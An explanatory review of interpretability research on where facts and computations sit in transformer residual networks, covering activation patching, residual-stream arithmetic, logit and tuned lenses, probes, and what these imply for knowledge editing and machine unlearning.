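# Whether Computations Have a Location in Residual Networks, and What This Means for Editing and Unlearning

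## What it means for a computation to have a location

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text by predicting what comes next. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers (32 in a mid-sized model, 96 in GPT-3). A trained model can name capital cities, birthplaces and native languages without looking anything up, so the information must somehow be in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Localization is any procedure for identifying the layers, or the smaller parts inside them, that are responsible for a given fact or behaviour.

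A procedure for finding where a computation happens would be useful to people who want to correct a fact, erase personal data or remove dangerous knowledge. It is less clear whether computations in a transformer have locations to find. Every layer adds its output to a running sum that all later layers receive. Information added at one layer is therefore available at many later ones, and several layers can contribute the same information.

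### The parts of a transformer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the example prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a competent model completes with "German".

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer consists of several heads running in parallel, and each head copies information from some token positions to others. Without attention, no information about Merkel could reach the last token, "is", where the model makes its prediction. The other sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes the vector at each position separately.

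Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it:

x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel because it does no processing and the layers exchange information only through it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model answers "German" if that token has the highest logit.

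MLPs hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and most claims about where facts sit are claims about MLPs. The usual way of thinking about them comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the incoming vector, each key kᵢ is a row of the MLP's first weight matrix, and each value vector vᵢ is a row of its second. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key. The function f typically sets negative products to zero, and its output is the activation, the weight on vᵢ in the sum. If the vector at "Merkel" produces an activation of 3 for the first key, 0.5 for the second and zero for the rest, the MLP adds 3v₁ + 0.5v₂ to the stream, where v₁ might raise the logit of "German". A layer typically has four times as many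 key-value pairs as the stream has dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

The measurements don't support reading "memory" as one fact stored in each key-value pair. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 pairs per layer. They had graduate students read the texts that most strongly activated 160 sampled keys, and the students found a recognizable pattern for every key, such as television shows or ranges of time. But a typical input activated between a tenth and a half of the pairs in a layer. In at least roughly 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single value vector in it, so the output of even one MLP is usually a blend of value vectors.

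### Five questions in one word

"Where is the fact?" can mean at least five things. An invented circuit, simplified from mechanisms that researchers report in real models, is enough to pull them apart. Suppose a 32-layer model handles the Merkel prompt like this, with each name as a single token:

- At layer 4, an attention head copies "Angela" to the position of "Merkel".
- At layer 8, an MLP key responds to the two names together, and its value vector adds "German" to the stream.
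- At layer 14, a second MLP can add the same thing, but does so only if the stream contains no language yet.
- At layer 20, attention carries the language from the name to the last token, where it raises the logit of "German".

One question is where an observer can read the answer using a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's internal activations. A probe for native language would succeed at the position of "Merkel" from layer 8 through the final layer because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. Most layers in that range only pass the answer along.

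A computation's location can also mean the parts that are necessary for it. Deleting the output of the head at layer 4 removes the answer "German", because neither MLP then receives the full name. Deleting the output of the MLP at layer 8 doesn't change the answer, because layer 14 compensates. The necessary layers in this circuit are therefore 4 and 20, though neither contains anything about Merkel or German.

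Testing for sufficiency gives a different location again. In this test, the model runs on the same prompt about Bill Gates, which yields "English", with activations pasted in from the Merkel run. Pasting in the MLP output of layer 8 changes the answer to "German", so layer 8 is sufficient, even though it isn't necessary. Layer 4 is necessary, but pasting in its attention output produces "Angela Gates", a name that doesn't refer to anyone in particular, so it isn't sufficient.

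*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the asymmetry with logic gates. If an output requires both A and B, breaking either one destroys it, but repairing only one in a broken run does not restore it. If either A or B is enough, repairing one restores the output, but breaking only one has no effect. Which components a researcher finds therefore depends partly on whether the experiment breaks or repairs them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds that a step-by-step search based on repair can miss one or both components of an "and" pair.

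Real models show the same split. Hochman and colleagues took 2,000 factual prompts that each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, answered correctly. For each prompt, they looked for the earliest layer at which they could freeze the vector at the name, feed that frozen vector to every later layer, and still get the right answer. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. Replacing the name's vector with another entity's from that layer on destroyed the answer in more than 99% of cases. Yet the frozen vector was often not enough by itself. When the earlier layers carried another entity's activations, the answer failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen. For about 80% of the prompts, the search also found a second set of layers that could produce the answer, and a layer that is necessary in one set may be absent from the other.

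The location of a fact can also mean the weights that training changed to store it. In the invented circuit, these are the MLP weights at layers 8 and 14. The head at layer 4 joins first names to surnames for everybody, so storing the fact about Merkel changed its weights little. The layer 14 MLP adds nothing during an ordinary run, so an experimenter who looks only at active components will miss it.

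For facts from a model's original training, this question is very hard to answer because every training step mixes many texts and can change all the weights. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, allows a cleaner comparison. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films and actors, then ran each model with the fine-tuned weights at chosen token positions and the original weights at the rest. Using the fine-tuned weights at just the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and in some cases one of those positions was enough. Using them everywhere except those two positions gave accuracy near zero. So fine-tuning had built two routes to the same fact, one that adds information to the model's representation of the name as it processes it and one that retrieves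 the fact just before the answer.

The remaining question is where changing the weights changes the output. Someone could give layer 12 a new key that matches "Angela Merkel" and a value vector that cancels "German" and adds "French". The model would then answer "French", although layer 12 never held the fact and layers 8 and 14 still do. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. Later experiments found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layers are best to edit. Hochman and colleagues suggest this is because an edit works by intervening at a stage that the computation has to pass through, which need not be where the knowledge is stored.

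Reading, necessity and sufficiency concern activations, which exist at a particular token during a particular run, while storage and editing concern weights, which the model applies to every token it processes. A finding about activations at the word "Merkel" therefore does not directly identify which weights to change.

### Depth and width

A computation's location can be defined by depth, such as "layer 8", or by width, as a set of heads, neurons or single weights spread across every layer. Meng and colleagues made a claim about depth when they located factual recall in the MLPs of certain middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

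Image classifiers provide the clearest early evidence that something can lack a location in depth and still have a fairly tight one in width. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave a random tenth of the training images wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorizing them. They then reset one layer at a time to its untrained state and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels even though the layer had been retrained without those images, so no single layer held the memorized labels. Switching off around five neurons, scattered over several layers, was often enough to change the prediction for a memorized image. The result may not carry over to facts about people, which are much more complex than labels on small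 pictures.

Later work on language models applies the idea to smaller units. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses MLP value vectors, selected from the whole model. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) uses individual weights.

Claims about location in width can more easily be empty, because the entire model counts as a location in width. Identifying a set of weights is informative only if the set is small and does not also serve much other knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attribution methods select largely the same neurons for one memorized passage as for other passages.

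### Editing and unlearning

Editing a model means changing its weights so that a chosen input produces a new output, such as "French" for Angela Merkel's mother tongue. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives the usual three standards. The edited prompt must produce the new answer (reliability). Prompts with the same meaning, such as "Angela Merkel's native language is", must produce it too (generalizability). Unrelated prompts must keep their old answers. The field calls this last standard locality, although it does not concern where in the model the edit is made.

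Tests of that last standard can easily be too lenient. Meng and colleagues argued that damage is most likely among close neighbours, so their benchmark tests other subjects that share the original answer. For Merkel, these would be other native speakers of German. When they fine-tuned the model GPT-J on single false facts, the new answer became more probable than the original for every edited prompt and for 96.6% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was still more probable than the new one in only 10.3% of prompts, down from 83% before the edit.

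Unlearning tries to remove content from a model without supplying a replacement answer. It starts from a forget set, the data whose content should go, and a retain set, the data whose content should stay. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition, in which exact unlearning produces weights with the same probability distribution as retraining from scratch on the retain set would. A model that meets this definition could still give the answer it was meant to forget. For example, a model that had never seen a word about Merkel's native language might well guess "German" from her name.

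Retraining a large model is too expensive to do on request, so most methods approximate it by adjusting the weights to minimize one loss on the forget set and another on the retain set. According to Boglioni and colleagues, such a method should change the answers to be forgotten, prevent paraphrased questions from bringing them back, leave other answers unchanged, and cost less than retraining.

Unlearning must also resist recovery, a requirement that the three standards for editing do not include. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppression, where the model stops producing an answer under normal prompting, from weakening the knowledge inside the model, and classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) sets a stricter ideal, that the final weights should carry almost no information about the forget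 set. Evaluators often use a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on other data and check whether the old answers return.

### Why anyone would want a location

Models memorize phone numbers, addresses and other personal details from the web, and privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased. Xu and colleagues note that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, though a court later overturned the decision. An operator who knew which weights held a phone number could change those and leave the rest alone. Lee and colleagues describe similar reasoning behind localized unlearning, which restricts updates to the weights that matter because unrestricted updates wipe out general knowledge along with the target. A known location would also help with checking the result. Querying the model cannot distinguish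 an erased number from one that is merely hard to extract, but comparing the changed weights with the known location at least shows whether the method changed the right weights.

Developers would like hazardous knowledge, such as the biology behind a weapon, to sit in a part of the model that they can remove before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to create such a part during training by steering chosen knowledge into designated weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries something similar in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain several alternative MLPs, by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can remove.

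These users do not all need the same kind of location. A company can correct an outdated answer by changing only layer 12 of the invented circuit. Someone who wants a home address erased needs every stored copy removed, which in that circuit means changing both layers 8 and 14. If the operator changes only layer 12, anyone with access to the weights can undo the change and recover the old answer.

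## What residual connections allow in theory

The invented circuit stored one fact at two layers. This is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which also lets a contribution move to another layer or split across several. This freedom is limited because some steps of a computation can't start until others have finished.

### The final state as a sum

Write e for the embedding, the vector that the model first looks up for a token, and aₗ and mₗ for the attention and MLP outputs of layer l at that token's position. After the last layer, L, the vector at that position is

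h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

In a 32-layer model this sum has 65 terms. The logit for "German" is the dot product of h, after a final rescaling, with the "German" row of the output matrix. Dot products distribute over sums, so if the rescaling is held fixed, each term adds its own amount to the logit, called its direct effect. If layer 8 adds 3 and layer 14 adds 2, the logit is the same as if layer 8 had added 5 and layer 14 nothing.

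Distance between layers does not in itself weaken the connection between them. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix one layer uses to write to the residual stream by the matrix a later layer uses to read from it. The product, which they call virtual weights, measures how strongly the later layer picks up the earlier one's output, however many layers lie between them.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that people often infer too much from the fact that a residual network's final state is a sum of its layers' outputs. Even a network without residual connections has a final state that is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest. The sum describes a finished run, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed one term, because the later terms depend on the earlier ones.

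### Paths through the network

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, spelled out this dependence for image classifiers. With an input x and three layers f₁, f₂ and f₃, the output is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + f₃(x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)))

In a three-layer residual network, information can pass through each layer or skip it, which gives 2³ = 8 paths from input to output. One path skips every layer, three use a single layer, three use two, and one uses all three. Deleting a layer removes half of the paths. A 32-layer transformer has 64 sublayers, two per layer, and therefore 2⁶⁴ paths, or about 18 quintillion, not counting the separate paths through attention heads and token positions.

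If each layer did nothing but multiply its input by a matrix, the output would be exactly the sum of eight path terms:

y = x + A₁x + A₂x + A₃x + A₂A₁x + A₃A₁x + A₃A₂x + A₃A₂A₁x

Real layers are nonlinear, so a layer's output for a sum of inputs usually differs from the sum of its outputs for each input. Suppose f₂ returns the amount by which its input exceeds 4, or zero if it doesn't. If x is 3 and f₁ adds another 3, f₂ receives 6 and returns 2. It would return zero for either 3 alone, so the 2 can't be attributed to either path separately. The MLP at layer 8 of the invented circuit works like this, since its key responds only to "Angela" and "Merkel" together.

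*The Residual Expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented a transformer's output as the sum of all its paths, until a commenter pointed out that this fails for nonlinear layers and the post's author agreed. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives a version that does hold for nonlinear layers by approximating each layer with a truncated Taylor series, which gives one term per path plus a remainder. The remainder doesn't generally vanish as the series gets longer, although in the paper's experiments the path terms alone could come close to the direction of the model's real logits. Information can therefore travel along any path, but a path's contribution to the output can only sometimes be separated from the rest.

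Training doesn't use all paths equally. Veit and colleagues found that the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of layers it passes through. In a 110-layer classifier, most of the gradient came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) adds that the effective paths get deeper as training goes on, so the bias toward short paths is strongest early.

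### When two layers can trade places

Whether it matters that one layer comes before another depends on how much each responds to what the other adds. Take two neighbouring layers, f and g. If f runs first, the result to first order is

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) ≈ x + f(x) + g(x) + J_g f(x)

Here J_g is the Jacobian of g, the matrix that converts a small change in g's input into the resulting change in its output. If g runs first, the last term becomes J_f g(x) instead. Swapping the layers therefore changes the result by about

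J_f g(x) − J_g f(x)

The two layers commute, meaning their order makes no difference, if both terms are small. Both matter because after the swap f runs on an input that contains g's output, which can change the result even if g is unaffected by what f adds. The MLPs at layers 8 and 14 of the invented circuit fail this test. If the layer 14 MLP ran first, the stream would not yet contain a language, so it would add "German", and the layer 8 MLP would then add it again.

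The terms can also cancel when neither is small. Garcia (2026) points out in *No Free Swap* that this happens when two layers compute nearly the same function, because J_f g and J_g f are then nearly equal. A harmless swap therefore does not prove that the layers work independently.

Garcia also estimated how far each layer's Jacobian can stretch a vector, using ten prompts per layer. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the average maximum stretch fell from 17.7 at the first layer to around 0.75 in the later middle layers, then rose to 2.2 at the last. In Pythia-410M, which also has 24 layers, it was close to 1 in the middle but reached 12.3 at the end. These are worst cases, and a layer's actual output may point in a direction that barely affects the next layer. Still, the estimates don't justify assuming in general that deep layers commute, which swap experiments test directly.

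### Layers as refinements of one estimate

Neighbouring layers might compute similar functions because they are refining the same estimate. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed this in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* for image classifiers, which are divided into stages with vectors of different sizes. On their account, the first layer in a stage roughly estimates a set of features, and the later layers refine the estimates without changing what the features stand for. If A is a feature's final value in the stage and aᵏ is its value after layer k, then aᵏ − A should average zero across inputs.

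They checked this by running 5,000 images through a 50-layer network. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero and its spread shrank from layer to layer. The fourth stage fit less well, with early values that were too low. A transformer keeps the same vector size throughout, so its shape doesn't mark where it would stop refining one set of features and start working on another.

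Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a reason to expect refinement. Let ℒ be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and let Fⱼ be the update that layer j adds to its input hⱼ. Expanding the loss to first order from some layer i onward gives

ℒ(final state) ≈ ℒ(hᵢ) + Σⱼ Fⱼ(hⱼ) · ∂ℒ/∂hⱼ

A layer's update lowers the loss if it points against the gradient, so training pushes every layer to take a small step towards a better answer. In the classifiers tested, the updates did point against the gradient, most clearly in the later layers. The earliest layers of some networks instead changed the representation drastically.

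The result carries over to language models, but weakly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B and found that at every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. This alignment is far stronger than chance would produce in so many dimensions, but it accounts for at most 0.25% of an update's squared length. Nearly everything a layer writes could serve another purpose, such as supplying later layers with inputs.

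In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found signs that refinement dominates only in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where updates were smaller relative to the stream and mostly reinforced its existing content. In much of the first half, updates tended to point against the stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. They also fitted linear maps between the layers of separately trained Qwen models of different depths, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seemed to spread similar computations over more layers, which makes it hard to treat an absolute layer number as a property of the computation.

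There is a simple reason why training might leave the layer open. Suppose layers 8 and 14 contribute c₈ and c₁₄ directly to the logit for "German". A loss on the output alone depends only on their total, so

∂ℒ/∂c₈ = ∂ℒ/∂c₁₄

The loss is the same for 5 + 0, 3 + 2 and 0 + 5, and its gradient is the same for both contributions, so the split must depend on other things, such as the random starting weights or the information available at each layer. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would push towards an even split. If each contribution were proportional to a single weight, the squared penalty would be 25 for 5 + 0, 13 for 3 + 2 and 12.5 for an even split. This argument covers only direct effects. If later layers also use a contribution, it affects the loss through those layers too, which can make one depth better than another.

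### Overriding and erasing

The same arithmetic explains how an edit can change an answer without removing the old one. In a simplified circuit, layer 8 always adds 3 to the logit for "German", layer 14 always adds 2, and the logit for "French" starts at zero. An editor then changes the weights of layer 18 in one of two ways.

| Change at layer 18 | "German" logit | "French" logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
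| None | 5 | 0 | German |
| Override: add 6 to "French" | 5 | 6 | French |
| Erase: subtract 5 from "German", add 6 to "French" | 0 | 6 | French |

A test that checks only the top answer gives the same result for both edits. But after the override, "German" is still in the stream at full strength. An attention head at layer 24 could read it and use it in a later sentence about which language Merkel gave an interview in. The new answer also leads by only 1, so a prompt that adds 2 to "German" puts the old answer back on top, 7 to 6. After the erasure, the same prompt raises "German" only to 2, and the new answer still wins with 6.

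Erasing from the stream is also incomplete. A head at layer 16 reads the stream before the edited layer runs, so it still reads "German" at 5. The copies stored in the weights of layers 8 and 14 remain too.

Models may erase some information from the residual stream on their own. Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so they write roughly the negative of what they read. Some attention heads showed a similar pattern when attending to the current token. Elhage and colleagues suggest that these neurons and heads free up space in the stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons that read from and write to it.

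### What limits the freedom

Attention imposes the firmest constraint, because a head can copy only what is already at a token when it reads it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Angela Merkel" and later "Angela" again, an early head first marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A later head at the second "Angela" then attends to "Merkel", because it is marked as preceded by "Angela", and copies it. This fails if the marks aren't there yet, and Elhage and colleagues' small models developed induction heads only when they had at least two attention layers.

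In the original invented circuit, the fact about Merkel must be added to the stream after layer 4's attention has joined the two names and before layer 20's attention collects the language. Attention runs before the MLP within each layer, so in theory any MLP from layer 4 to layer 19 could add it, which is 16 of the model's 32 layers. The steps before and after it determine how wide this range is.

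Nonlinearity further limits the choice of layer for a contribution. Moving a contribution from layer 8 to layer 17 doesn't directly change the final sum, but the layers in between no longer receive it, and they may use it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes the general point that adding a vector v at some layer does not simply shift the later states by v, because every MLP, normalization step and attention pattern downstream can change too. Some of those changes may offset the intervention, an effect known as self-repair.

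Normalization rescales the vector before each sublayer and before the output matrix, so a contribution that lengthens the vector shrinks the others. If the override above made the vector 1.5 times as long, the final rescaling would turn logits of 5 and 6 into 3.3 and 4. "French" would still have the higher logit, but the contribution to "German" would have shrunk without anything being subtracted from it. The stream also tends to grow with depth, so a late layer needs a larger output than an early one to have the same effect. Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay discourages the large weights needed to produce such outputs.

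Layers may encode information differently. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistical structure of the residual stream drifts with depth, so a vector that is useful at layer 8 may need to be transformed before it is useful at layer 28.

### Features that span layers

A feature here is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a recognizable property, such as "the answer is German". If the same information stays in the stream for many layers, analysing each layer separately will find it repeatedly. Researchers at Anthropic introduced two tools that let one feature cover several layers.

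A crosscoder is a small network trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a separate output vector for each layer. If "German" entered the stream at layer 8 and stayed to the end, analyzing each of the 32 layers separately could produce 25 copies of the feature, while a crosscoder could represent it once. But the crosscoder's feature would look much the same whether the later layers passed "German" along or added it again.

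A cross-layer transcoder is aimed at what MLPs add. Its features read the stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

predicted MLP output at layer l = Σₖ₍ₖ≤ₗ₎ Wₖ→ₗ zₖ

Here zₖ lists the active features that read at layer k, and Wₖ→ₗ converts them into output at layer l. One "German" feature at layer 8 could therefore account for additions at both layers 8 and 14. This describes the computation more simply, but it's a poor guide to where to edit, because changing layer 8's weights would leave layer 14's copy unchanged. In both tools, a feature's location is a profile over layers, which depends partly on how the tool divides up the computation.

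### Newer residual designs

Some recent models no longer use a plain sum. With plain addition, each layer's share of the stream shrinks as the stream grows. The team behind the Kimi models calls this dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), and replaced the sum with a design called Attention Residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the input to layer l:

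input = Σᵢ αₗ,ᵢ vᵢ

Here v₀ is the embedding, and every other vᵢ is the output of an earlier layer. The weights αₗ,ᵢ are positive and sum to one. They depend on a learned vector for layer l and on the earlier outputs, so each layer can draw more on some earlier layers than on others. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the earlier outputs as individually addressable.

When a later component can weight earlier outputs separately, overriding an answer is easier and erasing it is harder. In the example with 3 and 2 for "German" and 6 for "French", a component that puts weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 on the three outputs receives 2.25 for "German" and 0.6 for "French", so the old answer wins even though the layers' outputs haven't changed. A layer that writes the negative of "German" doesn't guarantee erasure either, because a later component can put little weight on that layer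 and more on the original source.

The weights record which layers a component draws on, but in practice this record can be coarse. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that groups its sublayers into blocks of eight (four full layers) and adds up the outputs within each block in the ordinary way. Later blocks receive only the total, so the ambiguity about depth remains within each block.

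Hyper-connections run several residual streams in parallel. A layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and writes its output back to them in learned proportions, and a matrix mixes the streams with one another. *xHC* (2026) explains that repeated mixing can amplify or weaken signals across depth when this matrix is unconstrained. *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) restored stability by constraining every row and column of the matrix to sum to one. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a model that uses a modified version with four streams.

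Much of the original argument still holds under this constraint. Because the columns sum to one, mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. That total is still the starting total plus every layer's output, with each output multiplied by the sum of that layer's writing weights. However, layers can read the streams in different proportions, so the location of information now includes its stream as well as its depth.

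Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested whether the streams hold different information. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, set two streams to zero at a given layer, and then restored one of them. Averaged over layers, restoring a single stream undid between 58% and 84% of the damage to the model's predictions, depending on the pair. They found no case in which two streams were sufficient together but neither was sufficient alone. Some streams, though, could replace others better than those others could replace them. The model passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts.

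Parallel streams allow training to influence where information is located. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) assigns different training objectives to different streams, whereas the standard design trains all streams on the same objective. Such a loss can favour putting information in one stream over another, but it doesn't by itself determine the layer at which the information enters.

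## Reading experiments: what can be decoded at each layer

The easiest way to look for a computation's location is to read the residual stream without changing it. Researchers run the model, save the stream after every layer, and apply a decoder, which is any procedure that turns a saved vector into an answer such as "German". They then plot the decoder's success against depth. The point where the curve rises shows where the decoder begins to recover the answer, which may not be where the model computes it.

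### The logit lens

The simplest decoder needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, called it the logit lens. It has four steps:

1. Take the residual stream h after layer l, at one token position.
2. Apply the normalization that the model normally applies after its last layer.
3. Multiply by the output matrix to get logits.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities with the usual formula (softmax).

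In symbols, with W for the output matrix:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The result is what the model would predict if every layer after l added nothing. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the earliest layers often gave nonsense, somewhat later ones gave words of the right kind, and the middle layers often came close to the final prediction. For example, an early guess for what follows "We train GPT-3, an aut" was "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive".

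nostalgebraist's explanation for why this works at all is that adding to a running sum tends to keep the same directions meaningful from layer to layer. Nothing guarantees this. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same outputs, and the logit lens would then show gibberish although no information was missing.

Some real models come close to this. Belrose and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token. The lens was also biased. When averaged over many texts, its predictions at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B diverged from the model's final predictions by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B diverge by 0.0068 bits.

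### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, translates the vector before decoding it:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. The vector approximates what the skipped layers add on average, and the matrix corrects for the drift in representation between layers. Training adjusts only A and b, not the model's weights, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

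"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tests the tuned lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. A translation fitted at one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers with only a modest loss, so the representations seem to drift mostly gradually from layer to layer.

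However, the tuned lens may decode a value at a layer where the model has not yet computed it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) argues that the lens can't learn more than the model has already computed, because it is trained to match the model's own output, but this is true only of the whole model, not of each layer. Suppose the stream at the last token holds Merkel's name from layer 10 and her language only from layer 20. The model goes on to answer "German" in such cases, so the map fitted at layer 10 could learn to convert the name into the language, and "German" would appear ten layers early. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* makes this objection in general terms, and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used the plain logit lens to look for intermediate values in DeepSeek V3 because the tuned lens is biased towards the eventual output.

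Some evidence suggests that the bias matters in practice. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested whether the logit lens or the tuned lens better predicts the layer where steering works best. Steering means adding a vector to the stream to push the model towards an answer. On analogy problems in Gemma-2-2B, steering worked best at layer 24. The logit lens predicted layer 24, while the tuned lens predicted layer 21, where steering had 8% of the effect it had at layer 24. Across five kinds of problem, the logit lens predicted the best layer or one nearly as good for four, and the tuned lens did so for one.

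*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, proposes another correction, the Jacobian lens. It replaces the fitted map with the average Jacobian from layer l to the final layer, taken over a thousand prompts. The lens measures which tokens would become more likely, at the current position or later in the text, after a tiny increase in some direction. The reviewer argues that a tiny change is less likely to set off further computation in later layers, so the lens should stay closer to what the stream contains at layer l. Even so, its readings are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the model. The reviewer replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, while a LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports a failure on an older and smaller model.

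### Probes and the usual curve

A lens shows which words the model might produce. A probe is trained on labelled examples, rather than the model's output, to detect a property the researcher chooses. It can therefore detect information the model is not about to express, including facts that an edited or unlearned model no longer gives as answers.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on facts in five open models. Their dataset, compiled with Claude, covers 4,610 entities (people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages) and 42 kinds of fact, such as a person's main language. At each depth, a linear probe predicted the output-matrix row for the answer's first token from the residual stream at the entity's name. They trained the probe on 80% of the entities and tested it on the other 20%.

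The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks for facts about people. A probe scores 1 if it always ranks the right token first in the whole vocabulary, and 0.5 if it always ranks that token second.

| Model | Score at the embedding | Best score | Layer with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.437 | 0.644 | 24 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.415 | 0.672 | 12 of 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.436 | 0.701 | 28 of 32 |
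| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.707 | 12 of 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.465 | 0.707 | 36 of 40 |

In all five models, the scores climbed through the middle layers and then levelled off. Once a curve is flat, the best layer depends on tiny differences in score, which is probably why Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B reach the same score at 30% and 90% of their depth. Ravfogel and colleagues put the best layer at roughly 50–80% of the way through, but only 4 of their 25 combinations of model and category fall in that range.

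A repeat of the experiment used only facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that each model could reproduce. For facts about which languages a person speaks, the probe ranked the right token first in 86% of cases at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and in 85% at layer 30 of 40 in Qwen3-14B.

Probes for different properties show a similar pattern, improving with depth up to a point and then no further. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) predicted whether a 70-billion-parameter model's response to a prompt would derail. Accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. In *AdaptiveK* (2025), a probe for text complexity improved up to layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and then got slightly worse.

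The shape isn't universal. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance on classification and retrieval tasks rose towards the middle layers, fell, and recovered near the top. So information that is readable at one layer can become harder to read at a later one.

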